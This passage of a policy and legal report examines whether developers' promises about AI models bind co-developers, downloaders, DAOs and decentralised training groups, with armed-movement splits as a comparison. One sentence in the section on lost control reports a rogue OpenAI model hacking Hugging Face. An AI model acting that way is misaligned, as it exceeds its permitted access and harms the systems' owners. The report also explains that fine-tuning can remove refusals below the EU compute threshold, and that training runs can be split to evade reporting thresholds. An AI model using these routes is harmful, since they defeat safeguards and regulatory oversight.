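| A written release agreement | Whoever the agreement names | The parties must bargain early, and researchers may give up some freedom to publish | A party breaks it, and a court acts too late |
| Sole custody of the weights | The organisation that holds them | The other developers depend on it for access to their own work | Someone leaks the weights, or the holder changes its mind |
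| Consent from every holder | The most reluctant holder | One party can block a release or demand something for its consent | A holder ignores the rule |

A release agreement would have been the cheapest option. It could have required any developer to give the others 14 days' written notice before publishing a new checkpoint, with more time if there was a safety concern. Notice matters because a court can forbid a release only if somebody asks it to in time. Once the weights are public, money is usually all the injured party can get. But the parties would have had to agree on the terms before they knew what the model could do or how much it would be worth. University researchers might also have refused a term that let a company delay their publications.

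When one organisation has sole custody of a model's weights, preventing a release doesn't depend on others keeping a promise. Stability provided the machines, so it could perhaps have let the researchers train and test the model there without downloading the weights. Esser and Rombach would have had little reason to accept this, since the method was theirs and they wanted to release the model under a very permissive licence, and they might have looked for another sponsor. Sole custody also helps the public only if the custodian is the careful one. Runway would still have released version 1.5 if it had been the only holder.

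Requiring everyone's consent gives the strongest protection against a hasty release, but it can also block a useful one. If the three organisations in the example each independently have a one-in-five chance of favouring publication this month, the chance that all three do is 0.8%. A company could also cite caution as its reason for refusing when it really wants to protect its own product from a free competitor. The parties could limit this by requiring a written safety reason for any refusal and letting an outside expert overrule unjustified refusals. They would still have to trust each other to follow the rule unless they encrypted the stored weights so that unlocking them required a key from each party, which would slow everyday research.

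### Later versions and the fate of Runway's page

Stability had much more control over version 2.0, which it released on 24 November 2022. The company trained it from scratch, published it through its own accounts and named itself as a copyright owner in the licence. It also removed sexual images from the training data, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. Mostaque argued that an open model must not be able to depict both children and sexual content. Meyer (2022) reported in Fortune that the new version made noticeably better images but that Stability's choices were controversial. Many users who disliked the filtering kept using version 1.5.

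If Stability had pursued its takedown request and won, it could have removed Runway's page but not the copies that people had already downloaded. Microsoft had the same problem when it deleted WizardLM-2. Meta tried to remove unofficial copies of its Llama model, but gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest its requests, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024).

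Runway took down its own page in August 2024 without a public explanation. Other users had already copied the model, so anyone can still download version 1.5, regardless of what Runway or Stability now wants. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes one copy as a mirror of Runway's "now deprecated" original.

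## Meta's Llama licence and the people who download the model

Stability AI could not stop one co-developer from publishing a model. Meta developed its Llama language models itself, but it has tried to hold everyone who downloads them, a far larger group, to its rules. The models are open-weight, so Meta's only formal tie to most of these people is a licence that many of them have probably never read.

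### How a download becomes a contract

A user accepts Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) by clicking "I Accept" or "by using or distributing any portion or element" of the model. The second route covers people who get a copy from a colleague or another website and never see the button. Anyone who accepts for an employer must have "legal authority to bind" it. Clicking does not give an engineer that authority, so the contract may at first bind only the engineer. If the company's managers then learn of the terms and build a product on the model anyway, they have probably ratified the contract.

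Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which the licence makes part of the contract, sets the limits on use. Users agree not to "use, or allow others to use" the model for a long list of purposes, including "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". They also agree not to remove the model's safety measures.

Anyone who passes on the model, an altered version or a product that contains it must "provide a copy of this Agreement". This works like the flow-down clauses between Anthropic and its partners, except that the distributor only has to enclose the document, and does not have to obtain a signature, identify the recipient or tell Meta. If a user breaks the terms, Meta may end the agreement, and the user must then "delete and cease use of the Llama Materials".

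The Llama 4 licence allows termination only if a user breaches it or sues over intellectual property, so someone who does neither can keep the model indefinitely. Meta mostly changes its rules by writing new ones for the next version. In *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, Mitchell (2024) noticed that version 3.1 dropped a ban on using Llama to improve other language models. The ban still applies to Llama 2 and Llama 3, so a developer who has both Llama 3 and 3.1 has to follow different rules for each.

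### ChatBIT

The best-known test of the military ban became public on 1 November 2024, when Reuters reported on a tool called ChatBIT in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). Six researchers from three institutions had built it on a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Two of the institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers adapted the model with 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could process intelligence and answer questions for operational decisions. They also planned to explore its use in strategic planning and command.

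ChatBIT may not have been very good. According to Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, its makers reported that it beat Vicuna-13B, another model built on Llama. Their measures mainly scored how closely a model's wording matched a reference answer, which is weak evidence of military value. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean". Reuters could not establish whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. But other Chinese defence researchers were also using Llama. Two from a state aviation company used Llama 2 to plan the jamming of enemy radar, and in one simulation it raised the scores of their jamming strategies by 25% to 31%.

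Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy", though Meta is not known to have sued anyone over it. GZERO Media reported that Meta also dismissed the role of one outdated model as irrelevant. The first reply addresses the accusation that Meta had allowed the use, and the second addresses the accusation that it had done harm.

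The researchers may not have accepted a licence that contained the ban. Reuters wrote that they used Llama 2, but gave the release date of the original Llama, February 2023. SiliconANGLE (2024) distinguishes the two models and links ChatBIT to "Llama 13B". Cheung's figure for the training data, one trillion tokens (fragments of words), also fits the original. Meta gave the original only to researchers whose applications it had approved, but copies leaked online within about a week. If ChatBIT's makers started from a leaked copy, they may never have agreed to any licence. Meta would then have had to rely on copyright in the weights, and that copyright may not exist.

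### Permission for some armed forces

On 4 November, three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to their contractors. Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, named Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril among the partners. Scale AI, which prepares training data, was adapting Llama to help plan operations and find adversaries' weaknesses. Some of this work had clearly begun before the announcement, so ChatBIT may have affected only when Meta made the announcement, or may have had no effect.

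Meta soon extended the permission to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union, according to *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Kaplan, 2025). Kaplan wrote that it was up to the countries themselves to use AI ethically and in line with international law.

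Meta kept the ban in its standard terms. The Llama 4 policy, published five months after the first announcement, prohibits military use and contains no exception for governments. Meta grants exceptions separately. Its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* invites requests from government agencies and others whose plans the policy forbids, and promises to consider each one.

Meta was entitled to do this because the ban is a promise that users make to Meta, and whoever receives a promise can normally waive it. Anyone who had read the policy as Meta's own commitment to keep Llama out of war had no right to object. Meta could give the German army permission to use Llama through a blog post and some paperwork, but it could not stop the PLA from using the model, because it had no way to retrieve or disable a copy on a computer in Beijing.

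### Three ways to lose control

After someone downloads a model, the developer's limits on its use can fail because the developer cannot enforce the contract, because the user has removed the model's safeguards, or because the developer does not know who is using the model.

If Meta had sued the Academy of Military Science under the Llama 4 terms, the claimant would have been Meta Platforms, Inc., because an Irish subsidiary grants the licence only to users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. The case would have had to go to a court in California. The academy would probably have claimed immunity as part of a foreign state, and a Chinese court would be very unlikely to enforce an American judgment against its own army. Meta would also have struggled to prove a financial loss, because it gives the model away, and it could not have checked whether the academy had obeyed an order to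 delete its copies. The same suit against a start-up in San Francisco would be quite practical. People harmed by a user have no rights under the licence, though they may have an ordinary claim against the user.

The safeguards are the refusals that a developer trains into a model. Further training can weaken or remove them, and the policy's rule against this restrains only people who follow the policy. Some people have good reasons to want a model with fewer restrictions. Hugging Face said it used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself against a rogue OpenAI model that hacked it in July 2026, because closed models restrict cybersecurity work, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).

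Refusals may not have mattered for ChatBIT. One question its makers showed it answering was about the US Army Research Laboratory, and a journalist or a student could have asked the same thing. Meta objected to who was asking, and a model usually has no way to identify its user.

Meta says in its FAQ that once someone has downloaded Llama, it cannot see what they ask or what the model answers. It provides an email address for reporting violations, but somebody has to notice one first. The public found out about ChatBIT because its makers published a paper, and a military laboratory that kept its work secret would probably have gone unnoticed.

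### When a modifier takes on duties in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, some people who modify a model take on a provider's duties, whether or not they have agreed to anything. The European Commission (2025) explains in its July guidelines that the provider is the developer who uploads a model to an online repository, rather than the company that runs the repository.

Someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm). The Commission assumes this when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification. The threshold does not apply to the original developer, whose later training counts as work on the same model, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the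 Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. Take a model with 70 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training it took about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, so the threshold for modifiers is 2.1 × 10^24. Three imaginary firms then train it further:

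| Firm | Further training | Operations | Share of the original | Above one third? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A law firm adds its own documents | 300 million tokens | 1.3 × 10^20 | 0.002% | No |
| A Polish company improves the model's Polish | 1 trillion tokens | 4.2 × 10^23 | 6.7% | No |
| A rival laboratory extends the training | 6 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10^24 | 40% | Yes |

The result can change if the original developer keeps its figures secret. The law firm Freshfields explains that a modifier who does not know the original computing power and cannot estimate it must instead use a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. If the model in the example has no systemic risk, the threshold falls to about 3.3 × 10^22, 63 times lower than the real one. The Polish company would then be a provider, even though it had done the same work.

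Computing power is also a poor guide to danger. Removing a model's refusals usually takes far less than a third of the computing power used to train it, so someone could publish a version without safeguards and stay well below the threshold. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a legal blog, says that whether a change is significant is judged case by case, so such a version might count. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed one third. On that reading, nobody would have a provider's duties for the removal of the safeguards. The Commission has a reasonable motive for the high threshold, because a low one would put heavy paperwork on thousands of small firms that make harmless changes.

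A developer can sometimes avoid being the provider if it clearly excludes distribution and use of its model in the EU, including inside other companies' products. A firm that builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway becomes the provider. Meta withholds the multimodal versions of Llama 4, which handle images as well as text, from individuals and companies based in the EU. But it lets companies based elsewhere sell products containing those versions to European customers, so it probably has not excluded the EU clearly enough to avoid a provider's duties.

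Unlike the rest of the licence, the European restriction treats each company in a corporate group separately. An American subsidiary of a French company may use the multimodal models, but its parent may not help to develop anything with them. By contrast, Meta counts the users of all a company's affiliates when it decides whether the company has more than 700 million monthly users and so needs a separate licence.

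### How well people follow model licences

Developers often fail in their duty to pass terms on at the first step, when they build an application on a model. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced the licences of 1.6 million models on Hugging Face into 140,000 software projects on GitHub. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, the application's developers dropped restrictive clauses by releasing their work under a permissive licence, which lets people do almost anything. Someone who builds on such an application may not know about a ban on military use. The figures cover only licence terms, though, and most of the applications may well be harmless.

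Large organisations are also careless with licence paperwork. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examines 462 models and datasets that 15 prominent organisations had labelled as permissively licensed. Permissive licences generally require only that people keep the licence text and the copyright notice. The paper reports that just seven of the releases included both, and that none of Meta's 133 or Google's 116 did. This makes it hard to believe that a licence will reliably reach the fifth or sixth person in a supply chain. It does not show that large companies ignore bans on use, which their lawyers probably take more seriously than missing licence text.

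Most leading open-weight models have no use restrictions for downloaders to pass on. Of the 500 covered in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), 61.4% have permissive licences. Another 17.8% have custom licences that include a use policy, and 3.4% are Google's Gemma models, which have a separate use policy. Standard open-source licences allow use in any field, so a developer who attaches a use policy to one creates a conflict, and the licence often prevails.

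### What a developer can honestly promise

Some critics think restrictions like Meta's are worthless. Cheung calls them "paper tigers" that rely on trust. The best version of this view is that a developer should promise only what it can do itself before release: test the model, train it to refuse certain requests, and withhold it if the results are bad. Its own staff control those steps, whereas a promise about what happens after release depends on strangers and may reassure the public more than it should.

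Restrictions can also fall mainly on people who pose little danger. Meta's FAQ gives the example of an electricity company that wants to use Llama to help manage a city's grid. The policy forbids this, and a law-abiding company will presumably obey even if its project might have improved safety, whereas the PLA's researchers had much less reason to obey.

The argument that licences work depends on large companies and hosting sites, which have lawyers, as well as assets and reputations to protect. A defence contractor that wants to sell a Llama-based product to the Pentagon needs to know that Meta will not accuse it of breaching the licence, which helps explain why Meta's permission was worth announcing. The data company Databricks lists the licence and use policy for each Llama model it offers and tells customers they are responsible for complying. A host can also remove a model when its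 developer complains, as Hugging Face considered doing with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

These arguments are compatible because they concern different users. A licence works reasonably well on a company that a court can reach and whose use of the model is visible. For everyone else, the developer's decisions before release matter far more than the licence. A developer should therefore not release a model that would be acceptable only if everybody obeyed the licence. Meta could fairly have told the public in 2023 that it had forbidden military use, but not that it would prevent such use.

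### Open-weight models in 2026

The best-known restrictions on recent open-weight models protect the developer's income. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K3 under its own licence in July 2026. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* describes the terms. Meta put a similar condition on Muse Spark Open in October, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*.

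| Model | Licence | Who needs a separate agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | Companies that sell access to language models and, with affiliates, earn over $20 million a year |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta's own | Companies that sell access to the model and, with affiliates, earn over $20 million a year |
| Muse Glimmer, a smaller Meta model | Apache 2.0 | Nobody |
| DeepSeek's models | MIT or similar | Nobody |

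Moonshot can enforce its condition much more easily than Meta could enforce the military ban, because a cloud company has to advertise a model to sell it. Webster and Xu, in *Kimi's Tightrope*, point out that almost every cloud platform exceeds the $20 million limit and will have to make a deal. They add that needing these deals creates a new risk for Moonshot while the US government considers ways to restrict Chinese models.

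Meta has become more selective about what it releases. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) calls this a clean break from Llama. Meta returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, whose Apache licence allows any use, including military use. It released Muse Spark Open in October but kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said that for reasons of security and performance the company generally does not release its most advanced technology. Wang also expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open, though Meta is no better able than in 2024 to tell a Chinese army laboratory from a Chinese start-up.

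More of Meta's promises now concern what it does before release. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because users can modify open weights, and that Meta said the model had passed release criteria based on the company's own safety framework. In August Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the company's independent directors would get the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models. The directors can use that power without help from the people who download the model, but Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors. The Trump administration has told developers that it will not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, so outsiders have to rely largely on Meta's own account of whether a model met the criteria.

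## Decentralised organisations: the Ooki and Lido cases and volunteer-run model training

Meta cannot control what people do with a model they have downloaded, but it is a company with officers who can make promises for it. Some groups have no such officers. In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), decisions are made by a vote of the people who hold the group's tokens, which are digital units that they can buy and sell. Software on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party runs, then carries out some or all of the results. Two American lawsuits have tested whether such a group can be held legally responsible for its actions. Some developers now train AI models in a similarly dispersed way, on computers owned by many separate participants.

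### How a DAO decides

Ooki DAO ran a platform on which people bet on the prices of cryptocurrencies. The *Order Instituting Proceedings*, a settlement between its founders and the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), describes how the group made decisions. A token holder first raised a proposal on an online forum. If it had support, the group could hold a non-binding "snapshot vote", followed by a binding vote on the blockchain in which holders' voting power depended on how many tokens they had. People the DAO had authorised then carried out the proposal. In September 2021, for example, holders approved the founders' plan to pay for marketing, software development and legal costs from the DAO's treasury.

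The software is therefore less autonomous than the name suggests. It can count votes, move money and change its own settings, but people still have to write the code and hire lawyers.

A token holder who announces on the forum that the group will never do something speaks only for themselves. A successful vote can give someone actual authority to make a promise for the group, but a later vote can reverse the policy behind it, and by then different people may hold the tokens. Votes on connected proposals can also contradict one another, as in List and Pettit's example of the three directors.

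A DAO's staff may also have apparent authority. Lido, the DAO in the second lawsuit, allegedly had more than 70 employees, including a business development lead who dealt with cryptocurrency exchanges. An exchange might reasonably have assumed that he could agree routine terms, but not that he could promise how token holders would vote the following year.

Software can make a few promises very hard to break. If a DAO's founders write a program that sends a tenth of its fees to a charity, and give nobody the power to change the program, no vote can stop the payments. This works only for things the program controls, such as money on the blockchain.

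### CFTC v. Ooki DAO

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner first ran the Ooki platform through a company, bZeroX. The company held "administrator keys" that let it change the software, suspend trading and redirect users' funds. It never registered with the CFTC, and it advertised its lack of identity checks as an advantage. On 23 August 2021 it handed the keys to the token holders of a new DAO, later named Ooki, and the platform carried on as before. Kistner told users the aim of the transfer was that "when regulators ask us to comply, that we have nothing we can really do".

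In September 2022 the CFTC settled with the company and its founders, Bean and Kistner, for $250,000 and barred them from taking part in the DAO. It held the founders personally liable for the DAO's violations because they had voted their tokens. In a dissenting statement published by the CFTC, Commissioner Summer Mersinger objected to punishing people solely for being token holders who voted. She preferred to apply the rules Congress had written for people who control or assist a violator. Those rules might well have covered the founders, who had also done marketing and other work for the DAO.

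The CFTC sued the DAO itself on the same day. A plaintiff must deliver the court papers to a defendant before a court can act against it, which was difficult because Ooki DAO had no address and no officer. The CFTC sent the papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted them on its forum, and Judge William Orrick accepted this. Four groups, including the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, asked him to reconsider. Some argued that a DAO is a technology, so suing it was like trying to hold the internet liable.

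Orrick rejected this in *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022), issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of California. He found that the CFTC was suing the token holders as a group over how they had used the keys. For the purpose of delivering the papers, they were an unincorporated association under California law, meaning people who had joined by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose, under a common name, in circumstances where fairness required treating them as a legal entity. Holders who abstained or voted against a decision still belonged because they shared the purpose of governing the DAO. On fairness, Orrick wrote that "someone must be responsible" for an unregistered platform.

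The DAO knew about the case, since its members had held a snapshot vote on how to respond. As a precaution, Orrick also had the CFTC serve Bean and Kistner, who still held tokens.

Ooki DAO never appeared in court. In the *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023), Orrick fined it $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations, and permanently banned it from repeating them. He also granted the CFTC's request to have the website shut down, which he thought might be the only way to give the ban any effect. According to the *Statement of CFTC Division of Enforcement Director Ian McGinley* (2023), the order also applied to firms that provided the site's hosting or domain name. The court could therefore enforce the order through those firms, even though it could not make anonymous token holders comply. Closing a website does not remove programs from a blockchain, so skilled users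 could presumably still have reached them.

Because nobody defended the case, Orrick took the CFTC's factual claims as true, so the judgment is a poor guide to how a court would rule if a DAO contested them. In a different federal court, users who had lost cryptocurrency in a phishing attack had sued Ooki's predecessor for negligence. In March 2023 the judge let the claim proceed on the theory that the DAO was a general partnership, according to Proskauer's *DAO deemed general partnership in negligence suit over crypto hack*.

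### Samuels v. Lido DAO

Lido pools its users' cryptocurrency for "staking", in which people put up a deposit so that they can earn rewards for verifying transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. Users get 90% of the rewards, and Lido and the operators who verify the transactions get 5% each. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 Lido tokens in spring 2023, sold them at a loss that June and sued, arguing that Lido should have registered the tokens as securities. Lido's three founders seemed to be out of reach, as one lived in Cyprus, one lived in the Cocos Islands and the third's whereabouts were unknown, so Samuels also sued four investment firms that had bought tokens.

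Judge Vince Chhabria allowed most of *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024) to continue. A company that appeared in Lido's defence argued that Lido was only software. Chhabria replied that the complaint described an organisation run by people, with a treasury, votes and employees. Under California law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". Each general partner is normally liable for all the partnership's debts.

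The defendants pointed out that a new partner normally needs the consent of all the others, whereas anyone can buy a Lido token. Chhabria answered that partners can agree to drop that rule, even without saying so, and that Lido's founders had apparently done this when they designed it. He then considered each investor:

| Investor | What Samuels alleged | Could it be a partner? |
|---|---|---|
| Paradigm | Bought 10% of all tokens, guided Lido's development and wrote code | Yes |
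| Andreessen Horowitz | Bought $70 million of tokens and said it would take part in governance | Yes |
| Dragonfly | Bought $25 million of tokens, then voted to sell itself more | Yes, though it was a closer call |
| Robot Ventures | Bought an unknown number of tokens in a joint sale | No |

Under Samuels's theory, a holder becomes a partner only if it can meaningfully take part in running the business, which is narrower than Orrick's view of Ooki, which covered every token holder. Miles Jennings, the general counsel of Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency arm, said that even posting in a forum could now make someone liable, according to The Defiant's *California rules governance participants are liable for Lido DAO's actions*. This seems exaggerated, since Robot Ventures got out of the case even though Lido had publicly called it a "strategic partner". But Chhabria left open whether later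 evidence would show a wider partnership that included everyone who had voted, so small holders have some reason to worry.

Judge Chhabria ruled that Samuels's allegations of a partnership were sufficient for the case to proceed, but he did not decide whether a partnership existed. The latest item in Law360's coverage of *Samuels v. Lido DAO et al* is from January 2025, when a law firm asked to help lead the suit.

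### Liability for the past and promises about the future

Both judges had to decide who could be held liable for something a group had already done. Someone who wants a promise from a DAO needs a person who can control what it does next, and neither ruling identified one. If Samuels wins, Paradigm may have to pay for Lido's failure to register its tokens, but Paradigm has only about a tenth of the votes, so it cannot promise that Lido will register them in future.

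Under partnership law, a general partner can usually bind the firm in its ordinary business, so if Lido is a partnership, its investors may have more power to bind it than they want. But the rule does not protect an outsider who knows that the partner lacks authority, and most people who negotiate with a DAO know that it decides by vote.

An outsider could get a better promise from the largest holders. Samuels alleged that Lido's founders and early investors owned most of its tokens. If holders with a majority signed a contract to vote for a safety rule, the outsider could sue any signer who voted against it. The contract would also have to bar signers from selling their tokens to buyers who had not accepted the same terms.

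### Legal forms for DAOs

Supporters of DAOs reply that a suitable legal form supplies the missing entity. Wyoming's governor signed a law in March 2024 that lets a DAO become a "decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association" (Cieplak, Wink and colleagues, 2024, *Wyoming Adopts New Legal Structure for DAOs*). The association needs at least 100 members, according to Blockworks' *Wyoming passes law to give DAOs a nonprofit legal framework* (2024). The law treats it as "a legal entity separate from its members" in contract and in claims for injury (quoted in CoinGeek's *Wyoming new law recognizes DAOs as non profits*). Fortune (2024) reported that the nonprofit can still earn revenue and pay its members.

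Few DAOs had used an earlier Wyoming law, from 2021, that let them become limited liability companies. Jennings told Fortune that shares in such companies generally count as securities, and that a federal law required the companies to report their owners, which a DAO with hundreds of thousands of members cannot do.

The reply is largely right about who can make commitments for the organisation. An association of this kind can vote to authorise an administrator to sign a contract, and the other party can sue it by name. If the members later vote to break the contract, the association is in breach and owes compensation from its treasury. Members are also much better protected from personal liability than Lido's investors, although an injured outsider may have only the treasury to claim against.

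The Wyoming form does less to settle who controls the promised conduct. The contract binds the association but not its members, who are separate persons and have promised the outsider nothing. The form is also voluntary, and founders who want to escape regulation, as Ooki's did, have little reason to choose it. The Lido ruling gives wealthy investors a strong reason to insist on a legal entity. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, a legal commentary on the case, suggests the same remedy.

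### Training a model on many people's computers

Developers usually train a large model in one data centre because the chips must constantly exchange updates over fast connections. Newer methods let each group of chips work alone for longer and then send a compressed update over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two uses of these methods. A large company can spread a training run over several of its own data centres and still make all the decisions. A community can also train a model with no central point of control, which makes the run harder to shut down.

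The largest community run described so far produced *Covenant-72B* (2026), a language model with 72 billion parameters. People could join without being vetted, but each participant supplied eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-centre chips not found in home computers. The project's research team designed the model and the training method, and participants chose only whether to contribute.

Each participant had a full copy of the model, spread across eight chips. The team also published intermediate and final versions under the permissive Apache licence. The team could presumably have ended the official run, but it could not have recalled the copies.

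Prime Intellect, an American start-up, kept more control over INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that it trained in late 2024 on computers across three continents. The company chose the model and the data, decided who could contribute, and published the finished weights. Its executives could have promised to stop the run, just as executives at any other AI company could. In 2025, Prime Intellect trained a much larger model, INTELLECT-3, on a single cluster.

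Prime Intellect, Covenant's developers and Nous Research, a start-up that coordinates training through a blockchain, did not sign the White House commitments of 2023 or the Seoul commitments of 2024. If one of them signed a similar pledge now, the pledge would cover the training runs it organises, but not what participants do afterwards with their copies of the model.

These models are still far from the frontier. Covenant's developers used about 1.1 trillion tokens of text, so by the usual rule of thumb training took 6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^12), or about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/210 of the threshold in California's SB 53. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says it is unclear how far such methods can keep up with the leading laboratories. But it warns that someone could split a run between cloud providers to keep each part below a reporting threshold, and that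 within a decade regulators could lose the ability to detect large training runs.

### A vote to pause training

Suppose 100 participants with identical machines are training a model that needs another 30 days. They have formed a Wyoming association, which has promised a government agency that it will pause training if tests find a dangerous capability. The tests find one, and a vote to pause passes with 60%. The 40% who voted against it hold copies of the latest checkpoint.

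The association can keep its promise. Its software stops accepting updates and its treasury stops paying participants. The remaining work amounts to 3,000 machine-days, however, and the losers can do it themselves if they have the code and the data, which open projects usually publish. How long they need depends on their share of the machines, which may differ greatly from their share of the votes if votes go with tokens:

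| Machines the losing side owns | Days to finish the model |
|---|---|
| 10 | 300 |
| 40 | 75 |
| 80 | 37.5 |

These figures assume that speed is proportional to the number of machines. The run need not crash when the majority leaves, because developers already design training software for unreliable volunteers. *Go With The Flow* (2025), for instance, presents a system that keeps training when participants drop out.

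The losers may not be breaking any rule by carrying on, since anyone may continue training the checkpoint if the project released it under an Apache licence. The association could instead have made each participant sign an agreement to stop and delete their copies after such a vote. It could then sue those who carried on, if it knew who they were. Without such agreements, the promise the agency has covers only the official run, much as a promise from Stability AI could not have covered Runway's copy of Stable Diffusion.

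A new vote can also lift the pause if voters with slightly more than 10% of the tokens change their minds or sell to people who want to continue. The association could require a two-thirds majority to resume training, but it should write that requirement into the original promise and specify there whether a simple majority can change it.

Developers could give the vote more force by dividing the model so that each participant holds only one part, though they would have to keep spare copies in case people drop out. If 100 participants share a model split into ten parts, with ten people holding each part, 40 randomly chosen dissenters have about a 96% chance of holding every part between them. With 50 parts and two holders each, 40 dissenters cannot hold them all, but the official run would stall whenever both holders of any part went offline.

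## Armed movements that split over a peace agreement

When the leaders of an armed movement make peace, members who disagree can leave with their weapons and keep fighting as a splinter group, much as people who lose a vote to pause an AI training run can carry on with their own copies of the model. Political scientists have recorded such splits across dozens of civil wars, and these records are the largest body of measured evidence on whether a leadership's commitment binds a divided movement.

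Unlike a rebel leader, a company has contracts and a payroll, and it can ask a court to stop departing employees from using what they took. A rebel leader may also depend on distant commanders who raise their own money. The rate at which rebels defect therefore does not predict the rate in companies, but the research helps show what makes a leader's promise more or less reliable.

### The IRA's ceasefire and the Real IRA

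The Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA) fought for almost three decades to end British rule in Northern Ireland. Its allied political party, Sinn Féin, could join peace talks only if the IRA stopped fighting. The IRA declared a ceasefire in 1994 but ended it in February 1996 with a bomb that killed two people in London's Docklands. It declared another ceasefire on 20 July 1997.

In September 1997, Sinn Féin entered the talks by accepting principles that included peaceful methods and the disarmament of all paramilitary groups. Two days later, the IRA said that it had problems with parts of these principles and was not itself a party to the talks. The 1998 agreement preserved this distinction by committing the parties to "use any influence they may have" to bring about disarmament within two years. Sinn Féin could therefore have met this commitment even if the IRA had not disarmed.

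In October 1997 an IRA convention backed the leadership's strategy, which gave the leaders actual authority for it under the movement's own rules. Michael McKevitt, the quartermaster general in charge of the IRA's weapons, opposed the strategy. He resigned with a number of allies and formed the Real IRA. The leadership lost people who knew how to get weapons and build bombs. *Fueling Factionalism?* (Duursma and Fliervoet, 2020) attributes the split to the ceasefire.

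The parties reached the Good Friday Agreement on 10 April 1998, and in May 71% of voters in Northern Ireland and 94% in the Republic approved it. On 15 August, a Real IRA car bomb killed 29 people in Omagh and injured more than 200. The IRA, which had promised to stop bombing, had kept its ceasefire. The Real IRA called its own ceasefire within weeks, amid public fury, but had resumed its attacks by 2000.

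The IRA missed the two-year deadline for disarmament. An independent commission under John de Chastelain, a Canadian general, witnessed the first destruction of IRA weapons in October 2001. In September 2005 it reported that the IRA had given up its whole arsenal, after checking what it had seen against British and Irish intelligence estimates. The commission's findings were good evidence about the IRA's own stores, but they could not rule out that individuals had kept weapons or passed them to the Real IRA.

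The agreement also gave members a personal reason to comply. Prisoners could get early release only if their organisation was on ceasefire, and more than 400 from various groups had been released by mid-2000. Real IRA prisoners did not qualify. Courts could do little to enforce either organisation's promises, but civil courts in Belfast eventually found four men, including McKevitt, liable for the Omagh bombing.

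### The FARC's agreement and those who refused it

The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC) had fought the state since 1964. Its leaders did more than most to establish their authority. In September 2016, delegates from its units approved a peace agreement at a conference. Voters narrowly rejected that version, and the leaders signed a revised one on 24 November.

One unit, the First Front, had announced in July that it would not disarm. The leadership sent a senior commander, Gentil Duarte, to regain control of the unit, but he joined it instead. In December the FARC expelled him and four other commanders. The FARC could then say that all its remaining members accepted the agreement, but this did little to help villagers in areas where the expelled commanders kept their troops.

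| | Northern Ireland | Colombia |
|---|---|---|
| People who stayed with the leadership | Several hundred active IRA members | About 13,000 accredited FARC members, including some 7,000 fighters |
| People who left | 100 to 200 Real IRA activists | A few hundred fighters in 2016; the dissident groups had about 1,200 by 2018 |
| Verified disarmament | The IRA's known arsenal, 2001–2005 | 8,994 weapons, 2017 |

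The figures for those who left are official estimates and much less reliable than the Colombian count of weapons. The figure of 1,200 also includes new recruits, so it overstates how many FARC members broke the agreement, but it shows how quickly a small group of defectors can grow. Colombia had one advantage over Northern Ireland in judging compliance, because the FARC gave the government lists of its members and both sides therefore knew fairly precisely whom the leadership claimed to speak for.

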